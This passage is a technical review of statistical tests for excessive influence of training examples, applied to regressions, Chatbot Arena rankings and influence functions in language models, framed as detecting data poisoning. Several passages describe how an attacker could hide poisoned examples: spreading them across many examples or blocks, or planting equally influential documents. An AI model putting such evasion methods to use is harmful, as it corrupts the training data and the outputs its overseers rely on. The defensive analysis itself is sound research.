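When the algorithm stops, the largest possible value of W − ηG is zero, so no set of size k does better. Konrad and Kuschnig checked the algorithm against an exhaustive search on problems with up to 50 examples and sets of up to three. The algorithm found the optimum every time, in more than 10,000 simulated datasets per design, while greedy search sometimes missed it. With a million examples and sets of 100,000, the algorithm took less than 0.2 seconds. Across all the sizes in that benchmark, it needed a median of three rounds and never more than six.

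The method requires that the influence have this ratio form and that the adjustment for other covariates be held fixed. Nonlinear models and outputs with several components need approximations. Hu and colleagues point out that a close variant of the general problem, in which the output itself depends on the deleted set, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

Greedy search is often good enough for the p-value. In data from seven microcredit trials, it usually came close to the maximal influence even when it picked a different set. The Mongolian trial was an exception. In one direction, an early choice led greedy search to fall further short of the maximum as k grew. Konrad and Kuschnig use adaptive greedy search for the block maxima, which introduces two opposing errors. Missing the best set in the full data makes the test too cautious, while missing it in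 the blocks makes the null too small, so the test finds influence excessive too often. Exact search removes both errors where it applies.

Finding the right examples also depends on choosing the right k. In another simulation, Konrad and Kuschnig planted two groups of three influential examples among 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000, and used a machine-learning method to remove the effect of other covariates. The estimated maximal influence was close to the value computed from the true model at every k. The selected set overlapped almost perfectly with the correct one at k = 3 and k = 6, which matched the sizes of one and both planted groups. The overlap was much lower at other sizes because the extra members were ordinary examples with nearly equal products.

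They recommend plotting maximal influence against k, in both directions, and looking for sudden jumps. This is a sensible way to explore a dataset, but a defender who uses the plot to choose k or the direction has to correct the p-value for the number of combinations tried.

### Fitting the null to block maxima

A block of N/M examples has fewer chances to contain an extreme value than the whole dataset, so its maximum tends to be smaller. For single examples, the correction for this is exact. The largest value in the dataset is the largest of the M block maxima, so if the blocks are independent and each maximum is below x with probability H(x), the overall maximum is below x with probability H(x)^M.

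For a Gumbel distribution with location a and scale b, H(x) = exp(−e^(−(x − a)/b)). Raising this to the power M multiplies the inner exponential by M, and since M = e^(ln M), the result is

H(x)^M = exp(−e^(−(x − a − b ln M)/b))

This is a Gumbel distribution with the same scale and a location of a + b ln M, the correction that Konrad and Kuschnig use. Suppose 1,000 examples have exponentially distributed scores with mean 1, and the defender splits them into ten blocks of 100. The block maxima have a location of ln 100 = 4.6 and a scale of 1. The correction adds ln 10 = 2.3, which raises the location to 6.9, or ln 1,000. An observed maximum of 9.5 then has a p-value of 0.072. Without the correction it would be 0.0075, because omitting it divides small p-values by roughly M.

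A Fréchet distribution needs a different correction. Its distribution function is H(x) = exp(−((x − m)/s)^(−α)), where m is the lower end and s is the scale. Raising H to the power M multiplies s by M^(1/α) and leaves m unchanged. With ten blocks, the scale grows by a factor of 1.6 for α = 5 and 3.2 for α = 2. Software that fits the generalized extreme value distribution defines location differently, so both the location and the scale change in that case. Konrad and Kuschnig describe a correction only for the Gumbel case, although one of their real-data results, on Boston house prices, relies on a Fréchet distribution.

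The paper's written procedure uses the larger of the two tail indices, whereas Theorem 1 requires the smaller one, which belongs to the heavier tail. Following the procedure literally would assign a Gumbel distribution to data with normal features and power-law residuals. This is probably a slip, because the paper attributes the fitted shape for the Boston data to the heavy tail of the crime variable.

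The procedure also does not specify the denominator of a block's influence. If the defender refits the regression inside a block, the denominator is the sum of squared features in that block alone, about 1/M of the total. With ten blocks, every block influence would be about ten times too large, and the test would almost never find anything. The defender has to divide by the sum for the whole dataset or rescale afterwards. Konrad and Kuschnig probably do one or the other, since the corrected location in their simulations is close to the true value.

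The defender has to trade off the number of blocks against their size. With few blocks, the defender estimates two parameters from a handful of maxima, then computes the p-value as if those estimates were exact. Standard large-sample formulas for the Gumbel distribution imply that ignoring this estimation error is enough to raise a nominal 5% false alarm rate to more than 10% with ten blocks and to about 7% with fifty. But splitting a 1,000-example dataset into fifty blocks leaves only 20 examples in each, and the distribution of the maximum of 20 values may still be far from its limit.

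### What the simulations tested

Konrad and Kuschnig simulated four kinds of clean data, in which the features and the residuals each followed either a standard normal distribution or Student's t with five degrees of freedom. They used datasets of 100 to 2,000 examples, with 1,000 repetitions for each size, and estimated 1/α for the maximal influence. The table compares the mean estimates with the values that Theorem 1 and its corollary predict.

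| Features | Residuals | Predicted 1/α | N = 100 | N = 500 | N = 1,000 | N = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0 | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Student's t | Normal | 0.2 | 0.143 | 0.151 | 0.160 | 0.173 |
| Normal | Student's t | 0.2 | 0.171 | 0.169 | 0.173 | 0.176 |
| Student's t | Student's t | 0.2 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.210 | 0.215 |

The simulations clearly separate light tails from heavy ones, as the choice between Gumbel and Fréchet requires. The estimates fit the predicted value of 0.2 less closely than Konrad and Kuschnig suggest when they describe the two as matching. In the two mixed cases, the mean estimate is still about 0.025 too low at N = 2,000. Chance cannot explain this gap, because individual estimates have a standard deviation of less than 0.04, which gives the mean of 1,000 estimates a standard error of about 0.001.

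Konrad and Kuschnig attribute the slow convergence with heavy-tailed features to the unstable denominator. The influence of one example equals its feature times its distance from the line fitted without it, divided by the sum of all squared features, including its own. An extreme feature therefore limits its own influence by enlarging the denominator. Among 100 examples with t-distributed features, the squares typically sum to about 167. A feature of 10 adds 100 to that sum, which makes the example's influence more than a third smaller than it would otherwise be. This effect fades as N grows, which is consistent with the steady rise in the second row of the table. When both distributions are heavy-tailed, the estimates are slightly too high, which fits the extra logarithmic factor in the tail of the product.

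The estimates of 1/α also vary. In the last case at N = 100, Konrad and Kuschnig label 0.15 and 0.28 as quartiles, but these values lie about 1.65 standard deviations from the mean, so they look like the 5th and 95th percentiles. If a defender's estimate varied that much, the 5% threshold would fall anywhere from 1.6 to 2.3 times the typical maximum.

A second set of simulations tested the location and scale estimated from block maxima. The corrected location was nearly unbiased, but the scale was slightly too low, a known weakness of maximum likelihood for these distributions. Konrad and Kuschnig consider the fit good enough in practice. But an error in the scale affects both the width of the null distribution and the location correction, where the scale multiplies ln M. If the fitted scale were 10% too low with ten blocks (M = 10), a nominal false alarm rate of 5% would become 8%, and one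 of 0.1% would become 0.25%.

Neither set of simulations measured how often the complete test flags clean data or how often it detects planted examples. Measuring these rates would require running every step, including the search and the removal of the tested set, on many datasets known to be clean or to contain planted examples. Accurate shape and location estimates don't guarantee a correct false alarm rate, and two steps of the procedure can distort it considerably. The false alarm rates below are not from Konrad and Kuschnig.

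### Removing the tested set before fitting the null

Konrad and Kuschnig leave the most influential set out of the blocks "for robustness". This is right if the set is poison, because including it would inflate one of the block maxima and make the poison look more normal. If the data are clean, the set is the top of the distribution that the defender wants to estimate, and leaving it out makes the null too small.

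With the same 1,000 exponential scores, k = 1 and ten blocks, removing the largest score lowers the maximum of its block and lowers the spread of the ten maxima even more. A Gumbel distribution fitted to the resulting maxima has, on average, a scale of about 0.86 instead of 1, and its location after the correction is 6.4 instead of 6.9. A nominal 5% test then flags about 12% of clean datasets. With fifty blocks it flags about 7%, because the removal affects only one maximum in fifty. These rates exclude the estimation error from having few blocks, which would raise them further.

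Removal also fails to keep the null accurate when there are more than k poisoned examples. If an attacker plants 20 examples with a score of 12 among the 1,000, a maximum of 12 has a p-value of 0.006 under the correct null. But a defender who tests single examples removes one of the 20 and leaves 19. On average, between eight and nine of the ten blocks will contain at least one of these, and so have a maximum of about 12. A maximum of 12 is then typical under the fitted null, so the test does not detect the poison.

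A defender can correct the first problem by simulating clean datasets with similar tails, removing the top set from each, and recording how often the whole procedure raises an alarm. Correcting the second requires a larger k, or a null distribution built from data the attacker could not have tampered with.

### Sets that span several blocks

The block correction relies on the largest single value in the dataset also being the largest in its block. The most influential set of two or more examples may not lie within one block. If 1,000 examples are split into ten blocks of 100, the ten highest scores will almost never fall in the same block, and each block will hold one of them on average. The best set in the whole dataset therefore combines examples from several blocks, and its influence exceeds that of the best set in any single block by more than the correction allows.

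The table shows the error for exponential scores with N = 1,000 and M = 10. Maximal influence is proportional to the sum of the k highest scores. The fitted distribution is a Gumbel with the same mean and variance as the sum of the k highest scores in a block, shifted by b ln M. The tested set stays in the data, so the errors come from the block correction, apart from a small contribution from the Gumbel approximation.

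| Set size k | True mean of the sum | Mean after correction | Clean datasets flagged at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5% |
| 2 | 14.0 | 12.8 | 12% |
| 5 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 51% |
| 10 | 55.6 | 40.3 | 96% |

For k = 10, an average clean dataset gets a p-value of 0.006. Using more blocks makes this problem worse, because each block's top ten then include lower, more ordinary scores.

One remedy is to use blocks only when testing single examples, where the correction is exact. To test a sum of k examples, the defender fits the tail of individual products, simulates datasets of the full size N from it, and adds up the k largest products in each. These sums give the null distribution, whose mean for exponential scores would be the correct 55.6. This method requires the products to be nearly independent, as the limit theorems do.

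Konrad and Kuschnig's written procedure doesn't make clear how their code scores the blocks, so it is uncertain how much the problem affects their published p-values. If the code searches each block for a set of the full size k and then adds b ln M, the p-values for sets of two or more examples are too small, and the error grows quickly with k. But such an error would tend to make large sets look highly significant, and they found no excessive influence in sets of 77 and 325 examples from two machine-learning benchmarks. Their code may therefore scale the set size or the influence in some other way.

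## Results on real datasets

Konrad and Kuschnig applied their test to six real datasets. The table gives the main results. It also gives each change divided by the standard error of the original estimate, where available.

| Dataset and coefficient | N | Examples removed | Estimate before and after | Change in standard errors | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain and income: extra effect of ruggedness in Africa | 170 | 1 | 0.321 → 0.244 | 0.6 | below 10^(−16) |
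| Sparrows: leg and head length | 1,295 | 1 | 0.011 → 0.219 | 6.9 | below 0.001 |
| Sparrows: leg and head length | 1,295 | 2 | 0.011 → 0.288 | 9.2 | below 0.001 |
| Law School: "Other" race category | 20,800 | 77 | −0.041 → 0.112 | 10.6 | not excessive |
| Law School: "Other" race category | 20,800 | 17 | −0.041 → −0.022 | 1.3 | 0.019 |
| Adult Income: "Male" | 32,561 | 325 | 0.062 → 0.099 | – | not excessive |
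| Adult Income: "Male" | 32,561 | 325 | 0.062 → 0.021 | – | not excessive |
| Boston Housing: crime rate | 506 | 6 | −0.108 → −0.035 | 2.2 | 0.001 |
| Communities and Crime: share of Black residents | 1,994 | 2 | rises by 0.046 | – | below 0.001 |

The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is excessive. Measured in standard errors, the largest change is not excessive, while the smallest has the lowest p-value. A defender who flagged every set that moved an estimate far would flag the 77 law students and miss the single country in the first row.

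These results cannot show how accurate the test is. None of the datasets has a version known to be clean, and several were already known to contain outliers or fragile results. The share of sets with excessive influence therefore gives no information about the false alarm rate on ordinary data.

### Terrain and African incomes

Nathan Nunn and Diego Puga reported in 2012 that rugged terrain is associated with lower incomes in most of the world but not in Africa, and attributed the difference to the history of the slave trades. Their estimate of the extra effect of ruggedness in Africa is 0.321, with a t-value of 2.53. In a 2022 version of their paper, Kuschnig and colleagues found that deleting two of the 170 countries makes this effect insignificant at the 5% level. Deleting five reverses its sign, and deleting eleven makes the reversed effect significant.

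Nunn and Puga had checked for influential countries by dropping those whose individual influence exceeded a standard cut-off, and had also tried dropping the ten smallest and the ten most rugged. The result survived, partly because the Seychelles masks the influence of other countries. Deleting countries in order of individual influence takes 20 deletions to reverse the sign. Adaptive greedy search takes five, deleting the Seychelles, Lesotho, Rwanda, Eswatini and the Comoros in that order.

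Konrad and Kuschnig tested the Seychelles alone and paired with each of the other four. The figures below come from their slides, except for the Lesotho row, which comes from the paper. The values in the last column come from applying the Gumbel formula to the published location and scale.

| Set | Influence | Location | Scale | Published p-value | Recomputed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seychelles | 0.077 | 0.020 | 0.004 | below 10^(−16) | 0.0000006 |
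| Seychelles and Lesotho | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.007 | 0.216 | 0.213 |
| Seychelles and Rwanda | 0.070 | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Seychelles and Eswatini | 0.077 | 0.020 | 0.004 | below 10^(−16) | 0.0000006 |
| Seychelles and Comoros | 0.061 | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Three rows agree with the formula. For the Seychelles alone, the formula gives a p-value between six and seven in 10 million, which is billions of times larger than the published bound. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because a p-value of 10^(−16) would require a scale of about 0.0015. The Eswatini row repeats the Seychelles row exactly, which looks like a copying error. If the Eswatini influence of 0.077 is right, the null distribution for the Rwanda and Comoros pairs would give a p-value of 0.0003.

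The finding for the Seychelles holds after these corrections. It also holds with a heavier tail. With the same location and scale, the p-value is 0.001 for α = 5 and still only 0.015 for α = 2.

The result for Lesotho is more fragile. The Seychelles and Lesotho are the two countries whose deletion makes the effect insignificant, yet their joint influence appears ordinary, with a p-value of 0.216. This p-value depends heavily on the fitted null, which has a higher location and scale for this pair than for the others. Under the null for the Rwanda and Comoros pairs, it would be 0.049. Such instability is unsurprising because only 49 of the 170 countries are African, so ten blocks would contain about five African countries each.

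Which countries are most influential also depends on whether influence is measured on the coefficient or the t-value. Three of the pairs have less influence on the coefficient than the Seychelles alone, so they can't be the most influential pairs for it. Greedy search had selected these countries because deleting them lowers the t-value, which a deletion can do by raising the standard error.

A small p-value also doesn't show why a data point has so much influence. Kuschnig and colleagues point out that the Seychelles was settled only in the 1770s and that the slave trades arguably never affected it. They also suspect survivorship bias, because small territories may appear in the data as separate countries only if they were rugged or prosperous enough to survive. When they control for population in 1400 or for land area, the effect is no longer significant, with t-values of about 1.6 to 1.7.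 The data for the Seychelles may therefore be correct and the regression wrong, in which case a defender who treated excessive influence as proof of tampering would delete a valid record.

### Probable errors in the sparrow data

Of the six datasets, the sparrow dataset most resembles corrupted training data. It contains measurements of 1,295 saltmarsh sparrows, and the regression relates head length to the length of the tarsus, a bone in the lower leg. On the full data, the slope is 0.011 with a standard error of 0.030, so there appears to be no relationship. Deleting one bird raises the slope to 0.219, and deleting a second raises it to 0.288. Both changes are excessive, with p-values below 0.001.

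Konrad and Kuschnig suggest that both records contain data-entry errors. The first bird is an outlier in head and tarsus length, which are adjacent columns in the data, and swapping the two values would make it fit the overall averages well. The second has the same value in both columns. These explanations are plausible but unconfirmed. Swapping the first bird's values back and rerunning the test would check the first explanation, since the excessive influence should disappear if the swap was the cause.

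Two bad records among 1,295 hid a clear relationship, and the test gave them very small p-values. But this is an easy case for detection, because biologists already knew that the dataset contained outliers, and a leg measurement entered in the head column stands out in a simple plot. An attacker can make poisoned examples harder to detect by choosing ones with ordinary-looking features and spreading the effect over many of them.

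### Large changes with ordinary influence

In the Law School data, the coefficient for the "Other" race category depends mainly on the 378 students in that category. Deleting 77 examples turns a significantly negative estimate into a significantly positive one. These 77 are 0.4% of the dataset, but if they all belong to the category, they make up 20% of it. Deleting the most influential fifth of a group will move the group's estimate a long way even in clean data. A defender should therefore compare the size of an influential set with the number of examples the output mainly depends on, which may be far smaller than N.

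The smaller set of 17 has a p-value of 0.019, but this result is doubtful. If deleting 77 examples raises the estimate by 0.153 and students in the category have roughly equal leverage, deleting the most influential 17 should raise it by at least 0.028. The published increase is only 0.019, so either these 17 are not the most influential set of their size or one of the figures is wrong.

Splitting the data into blocks could also leave the category's coefficient undefined. After a defender sets the 77 examples aside, about 300 students in the category remain, so each of ten blocks would contain about 30 of them. Deleting 77 examples from a block could then remove the entire category. The published test must have handled this in a way the paper does not explain.

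Konrad and Kuschnig also start from sets they had already singled out, such as one that reverses a sign. If they had considered just three set sizes, the simplest correction for multiple testing would require a p-value below 0.017, and the set of 17 students would no longer be significant.

The Adult Income result fits the theory better. Deleting the 1% of examples that most pull down the coefficient for "Male" raises it by 60%, and deleting the 1% that most push it up lowers it by 65%. Neither change is excessive, which agrees with the earlier calculation for deleting 1% of a clean dataset.

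Deleting a single example can reverse a conclusion even if that example's influence is not excessive. Kuschnig and colleagues found that deleting one household from the Ethiopian or Mexican microcredit trial reverses the sign of that trial's estimated effect. Neither household's influence is significant at the 5% level after the correction for the number of candidates described earlier. The estimated effects were so close to zero that an extreme observation could reverse them without being unusually influential.

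Kuschnig and colleagues warn that sensitivity to a few deletions does not make a result invalid. If a treatment affects only 1% of people, ten participants in a study of 1,000 account for the whole effect, and deleting them removes a genuine finding. Similarly, if only a handful of training documents cover a rare disease or an obscure programming language, they may have a large influence on the model's answers because they are the only source of the information.

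Looking at which observations are in an influential set can provide evidence beyond the set's p-value. In a separate study of how the slave trades affected trust within Africa, Kuschnig and colleagues found that 536 of the 600 most influential observations, out of 20,062 in total, came from Benin, Nigeria and Ghana, which were major centres of the Atlantic slave trade. This pointed to a real regional difference, and separate regressions found a significant effect only in the west. Konrad and Kuschnig recommend checking influential sets for duplicates and for observations from a common source. In a poisoning investigation, a shared website or upload date could be a clue in the same way as a shared country.

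### Boston Housing and heavy tails

The Boston dataset covers house prices in 506 districts. In the full data, higher crime rates go with lower prices, and the effect is highly significant. Deleting six districts shrinks the coefficient by two-thirds, and it is no longer significant. Crime rates have a very heavy tail, so Konrad and Kuschnig used a Fréchet distribution with an estimated 1/α of 0.29 and obtained a p-value of 0.001.

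An α of about 3.4 means that the fourth moment is infinite, contrary to the paper's Lemma 1. This does not matter in the limit, but 506 districts may be too few for the limit to be accurate. The standard errors suggest that they are, since deleting the six districts raises the standard error from 0.033 to 0.056. If the spread of the residuals stays about the same, those six districts account for about 65% of the variation in crime after adjustment for the other features.

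The theorem requires a nearly constant denominator, but here the smaller denominator nearly triples the set's influence. An influence function would estimate the change in the coefficient as about 0.025 instead of 0.073.

No block correction has been published for the Fréchet case, which adds to the uncertainty. If the p-value of 0.001 omits the correction, the true value is about 0.01 with ten blocks and 0.05 with fifty. The six districts clearly dominate the estimate, but the published p-value overstates the evidence that their influence is excessive.

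### Two pairs that cancel

Konrad and Kuschnig examined how four of the 1,994 communities in the Communities and Crime data affect the coefficient relating the share of Black residents to the rate of violent crime. Deleting one pair of these communities raises the coefficient by more than 22%. Then deleting the other pair lowers it by more than 10%, which undoes about half of the increase. Konrad and Kuschnig conclude that each pair has excessive influence but the four together do not.

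The published p-values do not match the Gumbel formula:

| Set | Size of the change | Location | Scale | Published p-value | Recomputed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.0456 | 0.0050 | 0.0021 | 0.0000008 | 0.000000004 |
| Second pair, after deleting the first | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 0.0022 | 0.014 | 0.0002 |
| All four | 0.0214 | 0.0076 | 0.0029 | 0.491 | 0.009 |

The paper doesn't state which distribution produced these p-values. A Fréchet distribution would give larger p-values than a Gumbel, but no single tail index α fits all three rows. With the published location and scale, matching the p-values would require an α of about 23 for the first pair, 3.3 for the second, and 0.1, an implausibly heavy tail, for all four.

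Both pairs remain significant at the 5% level under either calculation. The recomputed p-value for all four is 0.009, which would make their joint influence excessive as well, contrary to the original result. The case still shows how training examples with opposite effects can partly hide one another when tested as a group.

A search for the most influential set would avoid this problem, because it covers one direction at a time and would not combine examples that cancel. The risk arises when a defender chooses the group another way, such as by testing everything from one source. If that source contains several unrelated errors, their effects could cancel and leave the group's total influence looking unremarkable.

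### Rankings of language models

Rankings of language models can also depend on very few data points. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, and the difference between two models' scores determines how likely one is to beat the other. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that deleting two votes, or 0.003% of the data, moves GPT-4-0125-preview into first place ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview. In those two votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to much smaller models, Vicuna-13b and Stripedhyena-nous-7b.

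By contrast, Konrad and Kuschnig used 5,749 sentence pairs to fit a regression that predicts how similar people find two sentences. For one pair of nearly identical headlines, the predicted similarity was 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had to delete 2,545 sentence pairs, or 44% of the data, to push it above 1.

Nobody appears to have tested whether the two Chatbot Arena votes have excessive influence, and the change in ranking alone is weak evidence that they do. A tiny change in scores can swap two models that are almost tied. A test should use the difference between the scores as its output, because the ranking changes abruptly when one score passes the other.

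The theory for linear regression would also need changes. A vote's residual is the difference between the result, coded as 0 or 1, and the predicted probability, so its size is at most 1. The features are also bounded because they only record which two models competed. A single vote therefore cannot produce the very large products of residuals and features that lead to a Fréchet distribution.

The Bradley–Terry model also does not use the text of the prompts and answers. Every loss by GPT-4-0125-preview to Vicuna-13b has the same influence, and the study notes that the set of votes to delete may not be unique. An attacker's false vote would therefore be indistinguishable from an honest vote with the same result. To detect such an attack, a defender would have to test whether a model has lost to a weaker opponent more often than expected, or use information that the ranking does not use, such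 as who cast the votes and when.

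## How influence is distributed in neural networks and language models

In linear regression, the tails of the features and residuals determine how large the largest influence should be. Nobody appears to have proved a comparable theorem for neural networks, so their null distribution has to come from measurements on ordinary training data. Three studies of language models each estimated the influence of roughly a million or more training texts on a chosen output, and all found heavy tails. None checked the texts for poison, but almost all of them are presumably harmless.

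### Three measurements and their tail indices

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined four Anthropic models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Each query was a prompt with a completion, such as a chatbot's refusal to consent to being shut down, and they estimated how training texts influenced the log-probability of the completion. They computed influence functions with an approximation called EK-FAC, which makes it practical to account for the curvature of the training loss. A score of 1 means that one more copy of a text in the training data would multiply the completion's probability by about 2.7.

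A scan of more than 5 million texts produced influence scores for eight queries. For most of the queries, a power law fitted the top 500 scores better than any of six alternatives, including the exponential and the Gumbel. The three heaviest tails had exponents of 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57.

Subtracting 1 from these exponents gives the tail indices. If the density of a power law falls like x^(−a), integrating it from x upwards shows that the chance of exceeding x falls like x^(−(a − 1)), so α = a − 1. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* points out that the cumulative plot therefore has a shallower slope than the density. Grosse and colleagues print a formula that treats their exponent as α, but they also state that the nth moment is infinite when the exponent is below n + 1, which is true only of a density exponent. The three tail indices are therefore 1.1, 1.28 and 1.57, and the variance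 is infinite in each case. Most of the other queries have an infinite third or fourth moment, which puts their α between about 2 and 4.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method on two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million texts against 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. For each question, they plotted the top 500 scores against their ranks on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line. The average slope ranged from −0.32 to −0.38 across groups of questions.

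The slope of a ranked plot converts to α differently, because a ranked plot is a cumulative distribution with its axes swapped, as *Models of Universal Power-Law Distributions* explains. If the score at rank r is proportional to r^(−s), the number of texts scoring above x is proportional to x^(−1/s), so α = 1/s. The slopes here correspond to an α between 2.6 and 3.1.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how each training text affected one induction head in four small Pythia models. An induction head is a component inside the model that helps it copy patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, the head raises the probability of B when A appears again. The influence scores followed a power law with an exponent "close to 3" in all four models. Chen, Luo and Pan do not state which kind of exponent this is, so α could be about 2 or 3.

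| Models | Output | Published figure | Tail index α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 billion parameters | "paperclips_large" query | Exponent 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic, 52 billion parameters | "shutdown" query | Exponent 2.28 | 1.28 |
| Anthropic, 52 billion parameters | "water" query | Exponent 2.57 | 1.57 |
| Cohere, 7 and 35 billion parameters | Answers to 80 questions per model | Slopes of −0.32 to −0.38 | 3.1 to 2.6 |
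| Pythia, 14 to 160 million parameters | Strength of an induction head | Exponent close to 3 | 2 or 3 |

The index α varies a great deal between queries to the same model, so a defender would have to estimate it for each output. It may vary less between models. Ruis and colleagues found similar slopes in their two models, even though the models' scores were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02 across 36 prompts given to both. A defender might therefore be able to use the α estimated from a trusted model, but not that model's ranking of the texts.

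All three studies also reported how concentrated the influence was. The top 1% of texts accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence in Anthropic's 22-billion-parameter model. In the Cohere models the top 5% accounted for about 20%, and in Pythia the top 10% accounted for up to 50%.

Such shares are weaker evidence of a heavy tail than they seem. If positive scores followed a light-tailed exponential distribution, the top 1% would hold 6% of the total, the top 5% would hold 20%, and the top 10% would hold 33%. The Cohere figure matches this exponential distribution. Yet the top 500 Cohere scores fall much more steeply with rank than exponential scores, whose slope would be only about −0.09. The top 5% of texts is too large a group to reveal much about the extreme tail.

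### One dominant example in clean data

With tails like these, the natural null distribution for the largest score is Fréchet, provided the scores are roughly independent. Under this null, a single clean example can easily score far higher than all the others.

Suppose the second-largest score is s, and s lies in the power-law part of the tail. The largest score is then a random draw from the tail above s. The probability that it exceeds c times s is

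(cs)^(−α) / s^(−α) = c^(−α)

This probability does not depend on the number of examples or on the scale of the scores.

| α | Largest is more than 2 times the second | More than 3 times | More than 10 times | Ratio exceeded in 5% of clean datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 10% | 20 |
| 2 | 25% | 11% | 1% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.4% | 0.001% | 1.8 |

With 1,000 exponentially distributed scores, the largest would be more than twice the second largest in only about one dataset in 500. If the scores instead follow a power law with α = 2, this happens in one dataset in four.

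For the shutdown query, where α is 1.28, the top text would have more than twice the score of the runner-up in 41% of clean datasets. The ratio of the two scores would have to exceed 10 to be significant at the 5% level. A test of the maximum itself would require the top score to reach about ten times its typical size. The Cohere slopes imply a threshold of about 3 for either test.

The ratio is an attractive test statistic because the defender does not have to estimate the scale of the null. But its p-value depends heavily on α. A ratio of 3 has a p-value of 0.004 if α is 5 and 0.33 if α is 1. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) likewise finds that outlier tests are highly sensitive to whether the bulk of the data is exponential or follows a power law. The ratio would also miss an attacker who planted two equally influential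 documents, since the largest score would then barely exceed the second.

Testing larger sets does not avoid the heavy tail when α is below 2. Konrad and Kuschnig's theorem for growing sets does not apply in that range, and for the three queries with the heaviest tails, a single very large score can dominate the sum of even a large set.

### How much the top 500 scores can settle

If 500 independent scores follow a power law, the standard error of the estimated α is about 4% of its value. It is much less certain that the scores do follow one. Grosse and colleagues checked the fit with a method from *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), which rejects a power law when the p-value is 0.1 or lower. Two of the eight queries clearly failed, with p-values of 0.01, and a third had a reported p-value of exactly 0.10. The water query was one of the two, so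 its α of 1.57 may mean little. Ruis and colleagues fitted their lines by least squares. Clauset and colleagues warn that this method can produce substantially inaccurate exponents and doesn't show whether the data follow a power law at all.

Even a good fit would not settle whether the maximum has a Fréchet or a Gumbel limit. The scores could also follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the score is normal, though Grosse and colleagues did not list this alternative. A lognormal tail eventually falls faster than any power law, so its maximum has a Gumbel limit. But if the logarithm had a standard deviation of 1.5, the top 500 of 5 million scores would have an average slope of about −0.35 against rank, close to the slope of the Cohere scores. Over that range, the lognormal curve and the best-fitting power law would differ by at most 1.4 percentage points of cumulative probability.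 Chance alone typically produces gaps of about 3 points in a sample of 500, so the test would rarely distinguish the two.

The difference still affects the p-value. With 5 million texts, the 5% threshold would be 2.2 times the typical maximum under this lognormal distribution and 2.8 times under the power law. A top score of 2.5 times the typical maximum would therefore be excessive under the lognormal but not under the power law.

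Clauset and colleagues note that few empirical quantities follow a power law over their whole range, which is a problem for block maxima. The Anthropic fits cover the top 0.01% of texts. If the power law starts there, a block of 10,000 texts contains only about one score from the power-law region, and many blocks contain none. Maxima from blocks of this size would partly reflect the lighter body of the distribution, which could make the fitted tail too light. Blocks of 100,000 would contain about ten such scores, but a typical fine-tuning dataset is too small to fill even one.

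The null also has to account for the number of texts scanned. Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training data and expected to have missed some texts with even higher scores. Under a power law, scanning ten times as many texts multiplies the typical maximum by 10^(1/α), which is 6 for the shutdown query and 2.2 for α = 3. A defender who fits a null to a sample and then searches the whole corpus has to adjust for this, or ordinary texts will look unusually influential.

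### Large gradients and the choice of score

The top-scoring text for one of the Cohere questions, about the slope of a line through two points, was a table of times for a lunar eclipse in 1946. This question also had the 35-billion-parameter model's steepest slope against rank, −0.45, which corresponds to an α of 2.2. Ruis and colleagues suspect noise. No other question had an unrelated text in first place, but seemingly irrelevant texts appeared elsewhere in that model's rankings more often than in the smaller model's.

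The formula for the score helps explain such cases. A text's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's parameters. After the correction for curvature, the influence estimate is the product of the size of the query's gradient, the size of the text's gradient, and the cosine of the angle between them. The first factor is the same for every text, and the cosine lies between −1 and 1, so a power-law tail in the scores can come only from the sizes of the texts' gradients. A text with a very large gradient can rank at the top even if that gradient is only slightly aligned with the query's.

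Many researchers prevent this by dividing the influence score by the size of the text's gradient. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) does so for EK-FAC scores, so that sentences with large gradients do not dominate. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, normalized both gradients, which leaves only the cosine of the angle between them. They searched all 365 million passages used to train an 8-billion-parameter model and looked for those that most influenced its answers to factual questions.

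Without normalization, long and irrelevant passages often ranked highest. To check the scores, Chang and colleagues took one extra training step on each of the ten highest-ranked passages and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The average increase was 0.04% for passages ranked by the raw score and 1.95% for those ranked by the cosine. Much of the raw score's upper tail was apparently noise. This result applies only partly to the Anthropic and Cohere studies, because EK-FAC corrects for curvature more thoroughly than that raw score did. In a small comparison by Grosse and colleagues, 36 of the top 50 texts for a query about inflation contained words from the query when ranked with EK-FAC, compared with 10 when ranked with uncorrected gradients.

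Normalizing the scores also changes their null distribution. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so its maximum can have a Weibull limit but not a Fréchet one, and normalized scores can be close to normal in practice. The appropriate null for the same model and training data can therefore be heavy-tailed or light-tailed, depending on the score. A p-value from normalized scores tests whether a text is unusually well aligned with the query, not whether removing it would change the output unusually much.

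An odd-looking text that ranks as highly influential can have a real effect on the model. In the Pythia models, the texts with the most influence on the induction head included repetitive XML, lists of database entries, and a meaningless four-letter string repeated many times. An induction head exploits repetition, so these texts plausibly do help it form. A defender who expected poison to look like gibberish could easily mistake them for an attack.

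### Evidence from retrained models

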